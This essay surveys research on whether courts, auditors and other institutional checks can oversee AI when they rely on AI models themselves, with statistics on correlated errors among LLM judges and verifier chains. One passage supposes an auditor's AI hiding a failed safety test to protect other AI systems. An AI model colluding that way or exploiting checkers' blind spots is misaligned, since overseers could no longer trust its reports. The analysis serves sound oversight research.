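# Institutional checks on AI when AI systems do the institutions' work

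## The argument from institutional checks and the objection that it is circular

Societies rely on institutional checks as well as on the good character of their members. An institutional check is a procedure by which one body can detect, block or reverse another's wrongdoing or error. For example, outside auditors examine a company's accounts, people who suffer a wrong can go to court, and voters can dismiss a government. Some optimists about artificial intelligence (AI) expect these checks to restrain AI systems much as they restrain people, and conclude that AI needs no better morals than the average person. But AI systems have begun to do the institutions' own work. Government agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and execute policy, as Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) observe in *The Digital Gorilla*, while the legal standards for delegating power, giving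 reasons and reviewing decisions in court still assume that officials are human.

Most of the systems in question are large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and produce text. A developer trains an LLM on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word well, and then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The finished model can summarise a contract or draft a judgment. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a browser or a payment account, and lets it take a series of steps towards a goal. Such systems differ from human staff in two ways. A developer can run any number of copies of one model, so the assistant on a judge's desk and the one in a defendant's office may be the same program. Many institutions also rent their model from a vendor, the company that supplies it, instead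 of building their own.

### The argument and its missing premise

Written out in steps, the optimistic argument is short:

1. Developers train AI models on human writing, and the models acquire roughly average human morality from it.
2. People of average morality behave tolerably because institutions check them.
3. The same institutions will check AI systems.
4. So average morality is enough to make AI safe.

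The claim about training is disputable, since developers keep shaping a model long after it has absorbed the text. But even if the claim is true, the argument still needs the unstated premise that the institutions' staff are separate from the systems the institutions check. That premise was too obvious to mention when people did all the work of courts and audit firms.

Suppose an AI company announces that its new model passed every safety test, when the company's own records show that it failed one. An auditor compares the announcement with the records. A court hears a suit from investors who believed the announcement and lost money. Voters who have read about the suit decide whether to keep a government that left the company unregulated. The company's managers may be no worse than anyone else, and they mostly tell the truth, partly because they expect the auditor to look. Now suppose the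 auditor, the judge and the voters each use an AI assistant, and every assistant is a copy of the model whose safety is in dispute. The procedure is the same on paper, but it is now circular, because its soundness depends on the model it is supposed to check.

The second premise can also be used against the argument, because it attributes much of the tolerable behaviour around us to institutions rather than to people's morals. Anyone who accepts it must also accept that average morality is not enough without working checks.

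### The optimist's best case

The most careful version of the optimistic view does not rely on the claim about average morality. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but stayed under the control of people and organisations. They put little weight on making the model itself good, because whether an act does harm often depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email, for example, cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. They conclude that protection has to come from safeguards outside the model, such as email filters, access controls, financial controls and safety regulation. They argue that existing controls on consequential decisions already create "multiple layers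 of protection" against catastrophe.

A critic has to answer several parts of this case. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has performed reliably where less is at stake, and one that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail there. Dangerous fields also adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, including criminal risk scores, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Markets can punish carelessness too. Among the self-driving car companies they compare, the cautious Waymo led, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. For oversight, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls someone in when a system behaves oddly, tight limits on what each system can reach, and actions that people can undo. They oppose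 having a person approve every action because they expect that person to end up approving actions without checking them.

In 2026 the two argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that defences spread across society hold up better than any single chokepoint. They conceded that the United States government is bad at the ordinary policymaking this requires and that the transition to AI will not go smoothly by default.

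The strength of this argument depends partly on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI systems will be far easier to control if they are not much more capable than people working with AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that people already come close to the limit. Their test for persuasion is demanding. A model that persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity does not meet it, since people often donate willingly. The case for easy control would weaken if either prediction failed.

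A second weak point is that some of the toolkit's protections against AI are themselves AI systems. The promising controls that Narayanan and Kapoor list include language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

### Why institutions served people in the first place

The objection raises a more basic problem than faulty assistants. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why states and economies serve human interests at all. AI researchers use "alignment" for the degree to which a system does what people want, and the paper extends the term to whole societies. People keep a state aligned explicitly, for instance by voting, and implicitly, because the state cannot run without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives more weight to the implicit influence, which is easy to overlook because nobody has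 ever seen a state without it.

States have needed their citizens to run the economy and the administration, to pay taxes, and to serve as soldiers and police. Tax revenue depends on a productive population and on widespread voluntary compliance. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in tracing responsive government to this dependence. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators also depend on people. A government that mistreats the population from which it recruits its soldiers risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow it, and any officer may refuse an order.

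AI could loosen each of these ties. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to develop its citizens' skills, and one with automated surveillance and weapons has fewer officers who might refuse orders. Whether AI systems in those posts would refuse in their place is a matter for experiment. If AI drafts and interprets laws, the rules could become too complex for people to use unaided. Human officials might still review the decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this review may depend on more AI.

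The closest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their people. Their governments tend to be more independent of their citizens and can use this income to buy the loyalty of elites and the military. The parallel is only suggestive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive a fall in the state's dependence on taxpayers, although Norway still had human judges, civil servants and soldiers.

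Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the culture and the state could keep one another in check. The channels through which one restrains another can also spread harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both legislation and public attitudes. Fixing a weakness in one place can also move it to another. If automation takes people's wages and the state replaces them with payments, citizens no longer finance the state, and the state gains economic leverage over them. All of this could happen even if every AI system involved followed its instructions faithfully, so the optimist's premise about average morality is irrelevant.

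Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about the effects of competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business, so that firms profit from keeping humans in control. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that give it up. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right at first, and Kulveit and colleagues later. While a system errs often, a supervisor catches enough errors to justify the salary. Once errors are rare, the supervisor costs as much as before and catches fewer of them, so the firm has a reason to do without one even if the few remaining failures are the disastrous ones.

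### Checks that weaken together

An optimist can answer that a society has many checks and does not need all of them to hold. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why the number of checks may be misleading. Few legislators could set interest rates, for example, yet they hold a central bank to account in three ways: the bank publishes minutes, its officials must justify their decisions before the legislature, and politicians choose its leaders. These checks are independent in that weakness in one does not spread to the others. If the minutes explain a decision badly, officials still have to testify, and the governor can still lose the post. All three checks work because legislators, with economists on their staff, can see for themselves whether inflation is on target.

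If the legislators lose that ability, all three checks weaken at once. They cannot follow the minutes, weigh the testimony, or tell when a dismissal would be deserved. Rost concludes that checks that are independent when the gap in ability is modest fail together when it is radical, because each depends on the overseer's own capacity to evaluate.

Part of this is true by definition, since Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate well enough to sustain the checks. The case is also hypothetical, involving a single superintelligent authority, and Rost allows that the result might change if several AI systems checked one another. Present-day institutions are much closer to that exception. The advice to look for something that all the checks depend on still applies to them. In the example, the auditor, the court and the voters seem to be three separate checks on the company's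 false statement, but they amount to only one if they all rely on the same model to interpret the test records.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) make the broader and angrier claim that AI damages institutions even when everybody uses it as its makers intended. People who hand skilled work to a machine lose the skill, they say. Automation also removes the moments when somebody would have stopped to think or objected, and staff who deal with machines instead of colleagues lose the ties that make honest argument possible. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". That is too strong for their reasoning, which starts from what the technology encourages people to do, because institutions can refuse to use it that way. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, placed the article in the "prophetic genre" and found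 its remedies generic.

A human auditor who has not read a raw test record for five years may not be able to take over if the AI auditor fails. This point about skill is worth keeping despite the rhetoric around it, because it counters the optimist's reply that humans can step in.

Better-behaved AI would not remove every problem of this kind. In the March 2026 working draft *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe an agency that receives a million coherent submissions, all within the rules, and cannot process them. No single submission does any harm. But officials can no longer take a well-argued letter as a sign that a citizen put effort into the matter. This damages the same institutions that are supposed to decide what "safe" means and hold AI developers to it.

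### Humans have always checked humans

An obvious reply to this objection is that human checkers also resemble the people they check. Auditors often share a profession and a social circle with embezzlers, and judges share the prejudices of their time. Many human institutions have still worked reasonably well, so a check can have value even when the checker resembles whoever is being checked.

The reply correctly answers the crude objection that AI cannot check AI, but it does not show that AI checks will work as well as human ones. Human checks have also failed together. Rost cites the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when fragmented supervision, thin capital requirements and the lack of system-wide oversight made one another worse. When human checks succeed, it is largely because people differ, want different things and answer to different employers. Circularity is therefore a matter of degree,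 set by how far the soundness of a check depends on the thing it checks. That dependence is never complete when one person checks another, but it can be nearly complete when a model checks a copy of itself.

The dependence takes three forms, and the false statement can slip through by any of them.

A *shared error* is a mistake that both the checker and the party being checked make, so the check doesn't catch it. Suppose the company used an LLM to grade its safety tests, and the LLM mistook an evasive answer for a safe one. If the auditor's LLM reads the same transcript and makes the same mistake, the audit misses the error even though nobody has lied. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar case that involved no LLM, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. The internal validation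 relied on the same input, so the tool looked accurate, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases.

A checker with a *shared motive* detects the fault but sides with the party it is checking. The motive is a goal or disposition that need not involve feeling. For example, the auditor's LLM identifies the failed test but leaves it out of its report, because its training gave it a tendency to protect other AI systems or the company that made it. The human equivalent is a police officer who covers for a colleague. More skill does not help, since a more capable checker may just be better at leaving things out.

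*Shared control* exists when one outside party, such as a vendor, can change the behaviour of several checks at once. It requires neither a mistake nor any loyalty. If the company in the example supplies the model that the auditor, the court and many of the voters use, a single update could make all their assistants gentler about the company's safety record. Even an honest vendor has this power. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that governments that buy the leading models also take on the values developers have built into them, so authority over those values passes from elected officials to the developers.

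The forms call for different remedies. If the auditor replaces the company's model with a rival's, the company can no longer alter the audit with an update, so the shared control is gone. The shared error may remain, because rival developers train on much of the same human writing, and one can learn how often their models err on the same cases only by measuring it. A shared motive might also remain if it came from something common to both developers' training.

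## How shared errors weaken a second check

A second check is useful only if it catches something the first one missed. How much it catches depends on how often each checker errs and how often both err on the same cases, whether the checkers are people or machines.

### Two checkers

Suppose companies make 1,000 false statements about the safety of their AI models. An auditor's AI accepts 100 of them as true, and a court's AI accepts 50, so their error rates on false statements are 10% and 5%. The statements that both systems accept are the dangerous ones, because nobody objects to them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this kind of shared error false agreement.

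If the court's errors have nothing to do with the auditor's, the court's AI accepts 5% of the 100 statements that got past the auditor. That is 5 statements, or 0.5% of the total, which is the product of the two error rates. But some false statements are more plausible than others, and both systems will tend to accept the plausible ones, so the real overlap is usually larger than the product. Statisticians call the excess the covariance. To compare it between frequent and rare errors, they divide it by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of each checker's errors, which for an event of probability p is √(p(1 − p)). The result is the error correlation, r. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two checkers always err together. With p₁ and p₂ for the error rates and FA for the rate of false agreement:

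r = (FA − p₁p₂) / (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)))

Solving for FA gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

FA = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, the square roots are 0.30 and 0.218. If r is only 0.25, the correlation adds 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.218, or about 1.6%, to the 0.5% false agreement expected by chance. The total is then about 2.1%, so 21 false statements get past both systems instead of 5, roughly four times as many.

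The error rates also set limits on the overlap, whatever the correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The court's AI accepts only 50 false statements, so both systems can accept at most 50 of the same ones, or 5%. At that limit, the auditor's AI accepts every false statement that the court's AI accepts. Adding the auditor's check to the court's would then catch no more false statements, although adding the court's check to the auditor's would still halve the number missed. The minimum overlap is above zero only for poor checkers. Two systems that each accept 60% of false statements must overlap on at least 20% of them, however differently they are designed.

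### Panels that vote

The classic argument for adding more checkers is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then larger groups (of odd size, to avoid ties) are more likely to choose correctly, and their chance of doing so approaches certainty as they grow. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a group of three is right 90% of the time, and a group of nine is right 98% of the time.

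The theorem depends on independence because a majority vote corrects one voter's error only when most of the other voters do not make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because no voter influences another. Voters who never meet may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods, and these common causes push them towards the same mistakes. AI systems from different developers have a common cause of this kind because their training text overlaps.

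Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as more jurors judge the same evidence, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, no jury will be right much more than 90% of the time. In the misleading cases, a larger jury does worse. If each juror has a 30% chance of being right, the majority of a nine-person jury will be right about 10% of the time.

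A simple formula estimates how much information a correlated panel contains. Suppose k checkers each give a score, and each score has an error with the same variance, v (the square of the standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the average of the scores has variance v/k. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. The effective number of votes is the number of independent checkers whose average would be just as precise:

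effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Adding more checkers raises the effective number of independent checkers only up to a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.4, five checkers are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and no panel can be equivalent to more than 2.5.

| Checkers on the panel | Effective votes at r = 0 | at r = 0.1 | at r = 0.4 |
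| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| No limit | no ceiling | 10 | 2.5 |

The formula comes from survey statistics. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to panels of LLMs and found that nine judges provided only two effective votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits on its precision as "remarkably low".

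The formula treats all pairs of checkers as about equally correlated, so it can mislead for a panel of four copies and one outsider. It also counts effective votes without measuring their quality, so two from excellent checkers may be worth more than five from poor ones.

### Checks in a chain

Many institutional checks work in sequence rather than by vote, so a fault has to get past all of them. Suppose an auditor, a trial court and an appeal court each miss 10% of faults, and a catch at any stage is enough to stop a fault. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the faults, which is 0.1%, or one in 1,000.

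Now suppose that 30% of each stage's misses have a common cause, such as a type of document that all three stages' AI systems misread. Every stage then misses the same 3% of all faults. Each stage also misses another 7% on its own, but the chance that all three do so is 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.03%. In total, about 3% of faults survive, or 30 in 1,000 instead of one. Adding a fourth stage with the same weakness would barely change that number, whereas adding a fourth independent stage to three independent ones would cut the number of surviving faults to a tenth.

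Engineers who design backup systems call this common-cause failure. Three pumps from one factory give less protection than their separate failure rates suggest, because one design fault can stop all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has found that when a component turns out to be deficient, a substantial part of the added risk often comes from the possibility that its backups have the same deficiency.

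Faults rarely divide neatly into shared and unshared ones. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) gives each wrong answer its own probability of getting past a check. Early checks remove most of the easily caught errors, so the errors that reach later checks are mostly hard to catch. In Han's main example, half of the answers are wrong at the start, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation is 0.3. After three checks, 8.7% of the answers that have passed are wrong, compared with 2.6% if the checks were independent. After five checks, 4.7% are wrong, about twenty times the 0.24% expected under independence.

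If some errors get past every check of a given kind, adding more checks of that kind cannot remove them. Suppose that 5% of the wrong answers in Han's example were of this sort. Even an endless chain of checks would leave nearly 5% of its approved answers wrong. These figures are averages over unplanned errors. Deliberate deception is worse, because a dishonest company can look for the checks' blind spot and word its statement to fit, while an honest mistake falls there only by chance.

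Extra checks also reject some correct answers. Han constructs a case in which each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but almost all the answers that pass a long enough chain of checks are wrong. This happens when wrong answers that nearly every check accepts are more common than correct answers that nearly every check accepts. So a check that is useful once can do harm when an institution repeats it many times.

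### Measuring shared errors in language models

Han's mathematical examples use assumed correlations. Gorbett and colleagues measured the overlap between 15 open-weight models, whose internal numbers (parameters) anyone can download. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same claims from five datasets, which included one-line facts about cities and numbers, answers to trick questions, and statements about whether a film review was favourable. Comparing the models in pairs gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

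The experimenters measured each model's verdict both by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true and by training probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity. In the uncorrected answers, two models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. Much of this came from a general tendency to answer yes. With that tendency removed, the figure was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe. Almost all of the probes' advantage came from making fewer errors, because their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

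Measuring false agreement normally requires someone who knows which claims are false, but institutions often rely on a checker because nobody knows. Gorbett and colleagues partly solved this problem by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and this is clear without knowing which one is false. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens, which the paper calls the consistency floor, is a minimum for the rate of false agreement.

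Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible and the floor on false agreement is 6%. In the other 4, they accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is consistent and can't be distinguished from a correct answer without knowing the truth. After the experimenters removed the tendency to say yes, the floor was between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the share was as low as 5%.

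An auditor could use the method by asking two AI systems, in separate sessions, whether a model passed a safety test and whether it failed. If both systems answered yes to both questions, that would prove they share an error, because the model can't have both passed and failed. The absence of such answers would prove little, because a system that never contradicts itself can still be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no one can establish a higher minimum for shared errors from unlabelled verdicts without further assumptions about which claims are true.

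The obvious remedy for shared errors is to use models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used "mass-mean" probes, which compare a model's average internal activity on true and false claims, and "logistic" probes, which are standard fitted classifiers.

| | Same family | Different families |
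| --- | --- | --- |
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both types of probe but hardly changed false agreement, which rose slightly with logistic probes. This is partly because two of the families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Among the other three families, with mass-mean probes, mixing still reduced false agreement by only about one percentage point. The part due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the part due to error rates alone, which mixing does not reduce, stayed at about 5%. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

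Choosing the least correlated pair could even let more false claims through. On the one-line facts, that pair together accepted 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. Its errors overlapped less than usual, but its models were weak and made many more errors. Han recommends changing the model family as one way to make checks less alike, but these results suggest that doing so will often help less than expected unless the new model is also accurate.

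The experiment probably understates the problem for an AI that checks another AI's work. Its models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 models as authors with 15 as checkers, found that checkers accepted errors more often when a strong model had written the text. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to reject, while strong models built a coherent argument on an early mistake. However, the models in the Gorbett experiment had to answer without reasoning first, so their error rates may be too high for a system that works through a document.

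### Accuracy against independence

These results imply that an AI can be a better second check than a human, even though people err differently. The auditor's AI in the earlier example misses 10% of false statements. If a second AI misses 5%, and the correlation between the two AIs' errors is 0.25, 2.1% of false statements go undetected. If the second check is instead a human reviewer who misses 30% but whose errors are completely independent, 3% (10% × 30%) go undetected. The human would have to miss no more than about 21% to match the second AI.

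If the two AI systems are more alike, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, together they leave about 3.8% undetected, and the human who misses 30% becomes the better second checker. An institution therefore needs to know both the error rates and the correlation before it picks a second checker, and a vendor's accuracy figures provide only part of that information.

An institution can use both a second AI system and a human reviewer when the stakes justify the expense. If the human's errors are independent of both AI systems' errors, adding the reviewer cuts the undetected share from 2.1% to about 0.6%. This holds only if the reviewer reaches a verdict without relying on the AI's answer. A reviewer who reads the AI's conclusion first may adopt its mistakes, and the reviewer's errors are then no longer independent.

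## Whether AI systems err alike more than people do

Human auditors have always checked human accounts, and people also make the same mistakes. An optimist can therefore accept the calculations of how much shared errors weaken a check and still deny that AI checks are any more circular than human ones. Researchers can test this by giving people and AI systems the same cases and comparing how often two people, or two systems, err together. Very few have done so. Most studies measure only the AI systems, and a high correlation among those systems' errors does not show that people would err together less often.

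Two copies of a model that receive the same document and instructions will make mostly the same mistakes, and an institution cannot duplicate a person in this way. Asking the same model again helps only a little. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. The random variation between one model's repeated answers was independent, so averaging would remove it, but the model's typical error on each question would remain. Different models also shared much of that typical error. The correlation between two models was 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 when extreme questions had less influence. The dispute is therefore about whether different models share more errors than different people do.

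### Nine models and a hundred annotators

Kohli's study of nine LLM judges comes closest to a direct comparison. The judges came from seven model families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They read 2,000 pairs of sentences, half from each of two collections, and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They also chose between two explanations for each of 1,000 short stories. A hundred people had already labelled each item.

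Depending on the task, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. Under the formula for effective votes, these figures imply average error correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 for the models and about 0.08 to 0.16 for the people. On the first task, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent. Letting the models reason step by step reduced their effective votes slightly, to 1.9.

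The human figure is a rough estimate, because Kohli did not follow real panels of people from item to item. Kohli instead drew ten labels at random from the hundred that each item had received, as if all annotators were interchangeable. This gives a fair idea of how much strangers' errors overlap on average, but it cannot show whether errors overlap more between two people with the same training, and those are the pairs that institutions employ. Carelessness also looks like independence in this estimate, because random errors, such as clicking the wrong button, lower the correlation between people without making anyone a better checker.

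A more serious problem is that Kohli took the majority label of the same hundred annotators as the correct answer, so an error that most of them shared could not appear in the data. If 70 annotators misread a sentence in the same way, while the other 30 and all nine models read it properly, the models count as making the same mistake. All nine models were marked wrong on 51 items of the first task, and 36 of these came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the models' answer.

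Disputed items do not explain all of the overlap between models. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the models were still worth only 2.7 votes. On a separate test with fixed correct answers, where they picked the better of two responses to a request, they were worth 2.0. The overlap between models is therefore real, but it is uncertain how far it exceeds the overlap between people.

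A panel with few effective votes may also rarely be wrong when it is unanimous. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported claims about attributes such as colour and material. These 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet an expert who re-examined 100 of their unanimous verdicts found none wrong. A sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and the cases were probably easy, because the verdicts had also matched the label from the program that generated the examples. Still, the result suggests that Kohli's 9.1% rate applies to difficult and often ambiguous sentences, not to AI panels in general.

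### More capable models

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes tend to overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for models from the same company.

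Comparing models' shared errors with random choice is a weak test, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people may choose it too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Without Colombian lawyers' answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether this agreement is peculiar to AI or whether the wrong options would have misled people just as often.

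Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they agree often without having anything in common. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the rest by the most that was possible:

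similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It also accounts for how confident the models are, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

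The trend has continued in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers in 400 cases:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 of 6 |
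| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies, but together their votes were equivalent to less than one and a half independent votes. On a second set of questions, about which answer was safer, their correlation was 0.60.

The better models are still wrong together less often. With the error rates and correlations in the table, two small models would both be wrong in about 16% of cases, and two of the three leading models in about 5%. An institution that replaces two weak AI checkers with two strong ones will therefore miss fewer faults, but the second checker will catch a smaller share of the first one's errors, about 40% instead of about 53%.

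Something similar may be true of human experts, who rarely get easy cases wrong, so their remaining errors should cluster on the hard ones. Hossain and colleagues did not test people, but they tried to remove this effect among AI models by adjusting for how often the small models missed each question. The correlation among the leading models' errors barely changed. However, a question that is hard for a small model is not necessarily hard for a large one, so the adjustment may not have accounted for which questions are hard for the leading models.

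Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 among 15 models from nine providers. When Chen enlarged the group to 67 models, all of them got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), more than twice the rate Chen's statistical models predicted from the pairwise correlations. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because correct answers would be marked wrong. If the failures are genuine, a buyer who tried all 67 models would not have found one that solved these problems.

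### Forecasts

The largest reported gap between AI and people comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the figure almost unchanged. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

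That range comes from a 2014 study of human crowds, published before Metaculus existed, so the people answered different questions. Spiro's measure of error makes the comparison harder still. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answer "50%" to everything are both off by −0.5 whenever an event happens and by +0.5 whenever it does not, so their errors are perfectly correlated, although they share no false belief. Any two cautious forecasters will score high because the same events surprise them both. People who answered the same 568 questions might well have scored above 0.3. The models are also old, and AI forecasting has improved a great deal since.

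Spiro's data weakly suggest that the models inherited biases from human writing. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of a "yes" most on technology questions, by 25 percentage points on average, and the models overestimated it by the same amount. Across five subject areas, the correlation between the human and AI patterns of bias was 0.87. With only five subjects, the result could still be chance (p = 0.053), and the resemblance disappeared in questions that closed after ChatGPT's release. If models do inherit human biases, a human reviewer is a less independent check on AI than people might assume, because both may expect the same new technology to work.

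### Programs written by people and by AI

Engineers asked whether people make the same errors long before LLMs existed. Some critical systems run several programs, written by separate teams to the same specification, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written this way and found that they failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

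The computer scientists Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained why in a mathematical model the year before. Programmers who never meet still find the same inputs difficult. If half of all inputs never cause a failure and each program fails on 20% of the hard half, then each program fails on 10% of inputs overall. If those failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1% of inputs. But they fail together on 20% × 20% of the hard half, which is 2% of all inputs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to teams that work in different ways. If one team's hard inputs are easy for the other, their programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

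Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, repeated this kind of test with AI. They took three short problems from a programming competition site, where thousands of people had submitted solutions before AI assistants were common, and had 14 models write programs to solve them. They then paired the programs and counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program, for groups of programs with the same average reliability.

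| Problem | Failure rate of single programs | If failures were independent | Two human programs | Two AI programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3n+1 (longest cycle in a number sequence) | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 |
| Factors and Factorials (prime factors of a factorial) | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 |
| Factovisors (whether a number divides a factorial) | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 |
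| Factovisors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 330 | 657 |

On the programming problem 3n+1, pairs of programs written by people failed together about 60 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with about three times as often for pairs written by AI. This is the clearest evidence against the view that AI systems always err alike more than people do. On Factors and Factorials, human pairs did better among the most reliable programs. On Factovisors, whether human or AI pairs did better depended on how reliable the programs were.

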